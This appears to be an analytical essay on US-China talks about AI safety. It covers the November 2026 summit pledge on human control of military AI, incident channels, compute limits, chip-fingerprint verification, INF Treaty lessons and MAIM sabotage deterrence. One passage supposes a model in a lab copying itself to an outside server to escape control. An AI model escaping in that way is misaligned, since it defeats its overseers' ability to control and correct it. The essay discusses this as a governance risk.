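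Bessent said on 10 November that the United States aimed to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings with China. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

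Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both favoured minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced the agreement on military AI. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, but AsiaOne also quoted him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second promise is much weaker, because a general could approve an attack in the morning and let drones choose their own targets for the rest of the day.

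China's official account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A longer Chinese version, by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, adds that Trump named superintelligence as a field for cooperation, along with energy and farm products, but it doesn't mention a military pledge either. China may well have agreed to one, since it made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, but so far the details come only from Bessent. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

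It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the session as planned for that month, and the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen summit don't mention a session. Officials may have counted the summit as the session, or met without announcing it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

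### What they have not agreed

Neither government has promised to slow down, to limit its chips or training runs, or to admit inspectors. They have not said which tests a developer must run before releasing a model, or publicly defined what counts as an incident.

Incidents are hard to define. The Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, focuses more on models that escape or go out of control. Suppose a model in a Californian laboratory copies itself to an outside server, and engineers delete the copy an hour later. The model has escaped, but an American official might decide that it threatened nobody and not report it. Reporting it would also reveal to China that the laboratory has a model capable of escaping.

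According to the commentary, the two sides still need to decide how quickly to report an incident, what information to share and what happens to a government that fails to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who will staff the channel. These details matter because China has ignored such channels before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

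A working channel would still be useful. If an AI system attacked Chinese banks from American servers, a quick explanation might stop Chinese officials from mistaking it for an American attack. But the channel would be used only after something had gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin column, thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

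### Something to count

A binding limit must apply to something both sides can count. Nobody can count "dangerous AI", but training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make and which use enormous amounts of electricity. Most proposals therefore limit chips, or the number of calculations a developer may use to train one model.

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, drafted one of the strictest proposals. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4.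 Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in monitored data centres. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach the limit, so inspectors could safely ignore people with only a few.

A fixed limit becomes weaker as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ calculations after four years what would have taken 64 times as many at the start. The Institute's draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. That ban is far harder to check, because a few people can test a new idea on a small number of chips, and an AI may be able to do the work for them.

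A milder agreement might let development continue but require tests before a model's release. It would be easier for both governments to accept, and it would fit the aims Bessent described. But it would do little about a dangerous model that a company used only internally, for example to build its next model.

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called on governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross. With less than a month left, the United States and China have not announced any such agreement.

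### Inspecting without learning secrets

Satellites can find a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power lines, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. An inspector with access to the computers would know, but might also steal the model.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check a developer's account of its training runs without taking a copy of the model. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code calculated from the model's file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. The developer would also have to give an account of each training run, including the data and the training code. Inspectors would repeat small, randomly chosen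 parts of the run in a sealed facility that both sides trusted, and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

They wouldn't have to inspect every chip. If a secret run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them:

| Share of declared chips in the secret run | Chance of finding one among 30 chips | Among 300 | Among 3,000 |
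|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. If a country hid 10,000 H100s in an ordinary industrial building, they would use about as much electricity as a medium-sized factory, and in three months they could do slightly more calculations than GPT-4's training is thought to have needed. That is far too few to train one of today's best models, but enough for 30 training runs at the limit in the Institute's draft. An agreement would therefore need records of where chips went after they were made, including the millions already shipped.

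*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check an agreement, including security features inside the chips, separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and protection for whistleblowers. The idea is that a cheater would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues say that many of these tools have yet to be built or tested against determined attackers. A government has its chips in its own buildings and can spend years trying to defeat the tools. Even if nobody cheated, inspectors would have trouble repeating a training run exactly, because thousands of chips working together can produce slightly different results each time.

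Each government would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in a chip it sold to China, after American lawmakers proposed putting location trackers in advanced chips. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept an American monitoring device unless their own engineers can take it apart, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. The two countries would probably have to design the equipment together.

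### What happens to a cheater

An agreement also has to give each country enough time to respond if the other cheats. Suppose both have paused. Inspectors need four weeks to notice that one has resumed work, and the other needs two more weeks to restart its own project, so the cheater gains six weeks. That is tolerable if research goes at its usual speed. If AI has made research four times as fast, those six weeks are worth nearly six months at the usual speed, which might be decisive.

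Each country could reduce this gain by keeping its chips in a few monitored sites. To restart, it would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would warn the rival the same day. The rival could then resume its own work, cut off trade or threaten to disable the sites.

If America is seven months ahead, China would be more exposed to cheating. America would still lead after six weeks of Chinese cheating, while six weeks of American cheating would put China even further behind. China might therefore demand stricter inspections than America would need for its own safety.

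### A treaty that did allow inspections

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union, which had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, let Americans watch the destruction and visit its bases at short notice.

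The INF Treaty was easier to check because it banned a whole class of missiles completely. Any such missile found after the deadline was a violation, whereas inspectors enforcing a limit of 500 would have had to count them all. A complete ban on training runs above a certain size would have the same advantage if inspectors could recognise a banned run.

The negotiators also found a way to inspect a factory without exposing everything in it. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union made the SS-25, a long-range missile that was still legal but whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors lived beside the factory for 13 years and watched what came out of the gate. They used an X-ray machine to measure part of the missile inside its container, so they could identify the type without seeing its whole design. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a factory in Utah.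 Fingerprints from AI chips would serve much the same purpose as the X-ray machine.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could recognise a missile by its shape, but the same chip can be used to train a forbidden AI model or to forecast the weather. The United States and the Soviet Union also had little to gain from cheating, since each already had around ten thousand nuclear warheads on long-range weapons and a few hidden medium-range missiles would hardly have changed the balance of power. A hidden AI project might change it completely. An AI treaty would therefore have to catch cheating more reliably than the INF Treaty did, although cheating would be easier to hide.

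The end of the INF Treaty is also discouraging. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the two governments argued until the United States withdrew in 2019. Europe could tolerate a five-year dispute over one type of missile, but a secret superintelligence project would probably be finished long before a dispute of that length ended.

### Threatening sabotage instead

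Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can restrain each other even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate other states or lose control of the system. If every government knows this, none has much reason to seek a monopoly. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

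Under the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors, a government would first spy on its rival to find out what it was building. It could then secretly damage a training run, for example by bribing an insider or corrupting the data. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

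MAIM's big advantage over a treaty is that it doesn't require trust. It also gives the leading country a reason to be open. If America could show that it wasn't trying to build a system to dominate China, it would have less reason to fear sabotage.

However, governments would have trouble agreeing on what should trigger an attack. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the same data centre might be designing medicines or a superintelligence, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to mistake for anything else. If China attacked whenever an American company trained a larger model, the two countries would be in constant conflict, but if it waited for proof that AI was improving itself without human help, it might wait too long.

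The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this proof may never come. A better training method can speed up a project without requiring a new building that satellites could photograph. American companies already have models that they haven't released, so Chinese officials must rely on spies to learn what those models can do. They could miss a breakthrough or attack a project that wasn't close to one.

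Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon had more centrifuges than before. An AI company could keep copies of its model in several places and lose only a few weeks. If the leader in the race realised this, it would have a strong reason to protect its data centres and hurry, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and his co-authors want.

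The most serious problem is escalation. Unlike Iran at the time of Stuxnet, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. An attack on a power station could cut power to hospitals as well as computers, and the victim might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or satellites. Publishing a list of escalation steps doesn't guarantee that either side will stop partway through it.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that nuclear deterrence also lacked exact limits and survived many false alarms, and that an uncontrolled race would tempt governments to attack anyway. That temptation is a good reason to discuss red lines now. But once the two governments had agreed on which activities would justify an attack and how each could show it wasn't engaged in them, they would have settled much of what a treaty needs. The threat of sabotage might then work better as the penalty for breaking an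 agreement than as a replacement for one.

### Why sceptics expect no agreement

Sceptics can argue that better inspection equipment won't lead to a pause if neither leader is asking for one. Trump opposes strong restrictions on AI, and Kratsios rejects global governance. Xi talks about human control, but he has not offered to slow Chinese companies down.

The two countries would also disagree about any particular limit. China would object to a freeze at today's levels because it would keep America ahead. It has refused for years to join talks on limiting nuclear weapons while its arsenal is much smaller than America's. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would let China catch up, because America would have to leave far more computing power unused. American officials who think their lead protects the country would see this as giving up that lead in exchange for a promise.

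Past promises give either side little confidence in the other. In 2015 Xi told Barack Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets through computer networks. The thefts seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials said China had broken its word. In 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese sceptics can point out that America left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. A Chinese leader might wonder whether an AI agreement would outlast the president who signed it.

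America's openness might also put it at a disadvantage, because an American whistleblower could expose a violation much more easily than a Chinese one could. The same treaty could therefore restrain America much more than China, even if both governments signed it in good faith.

The biological weapons treaty of 1972 is an alarming precedent. Governments promised not to develop such weapons but didn't agree to inspections. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. Biology is more like AI than missiles are, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

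Even good inspections might not be enough. North Korea expelled international inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Other countries knew what it was probably doing and still failed to stop it. Aschenbrenner objects to an early treaty because either side could gain enormously by breaking it. His objection is even stronger when it comes to enforcement, since the cheater could become too strong for anyone to punish.

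This is a strong case against trusting an unverified pause, and it makes a binding limit in the next year or two very unlikely. It is a weaker case against smaller agreements, because two governments that distrust each other can still agree on what counts as an incident, answer each other's calls and compare safety tests. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, during the Vietnam War, and relied on satellites to check compliance because neither would admit inspectors.

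A serious accident could quickly make both governments fear losing control more than they want to win, though the sceptics assume this won't happen. The Cuban missile crisis changed priorities that quickly. Within ten months of it, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. They could move so fast partly because scientists had been working for years on how to detect tests from a distance. If an AI accident made Washington and Beijing want a pause tomorrow, they would not yet have reliable equipment to check that the other side was complying. Either government could pay to develop that equipment now without slowing its own companies or trusting the other.
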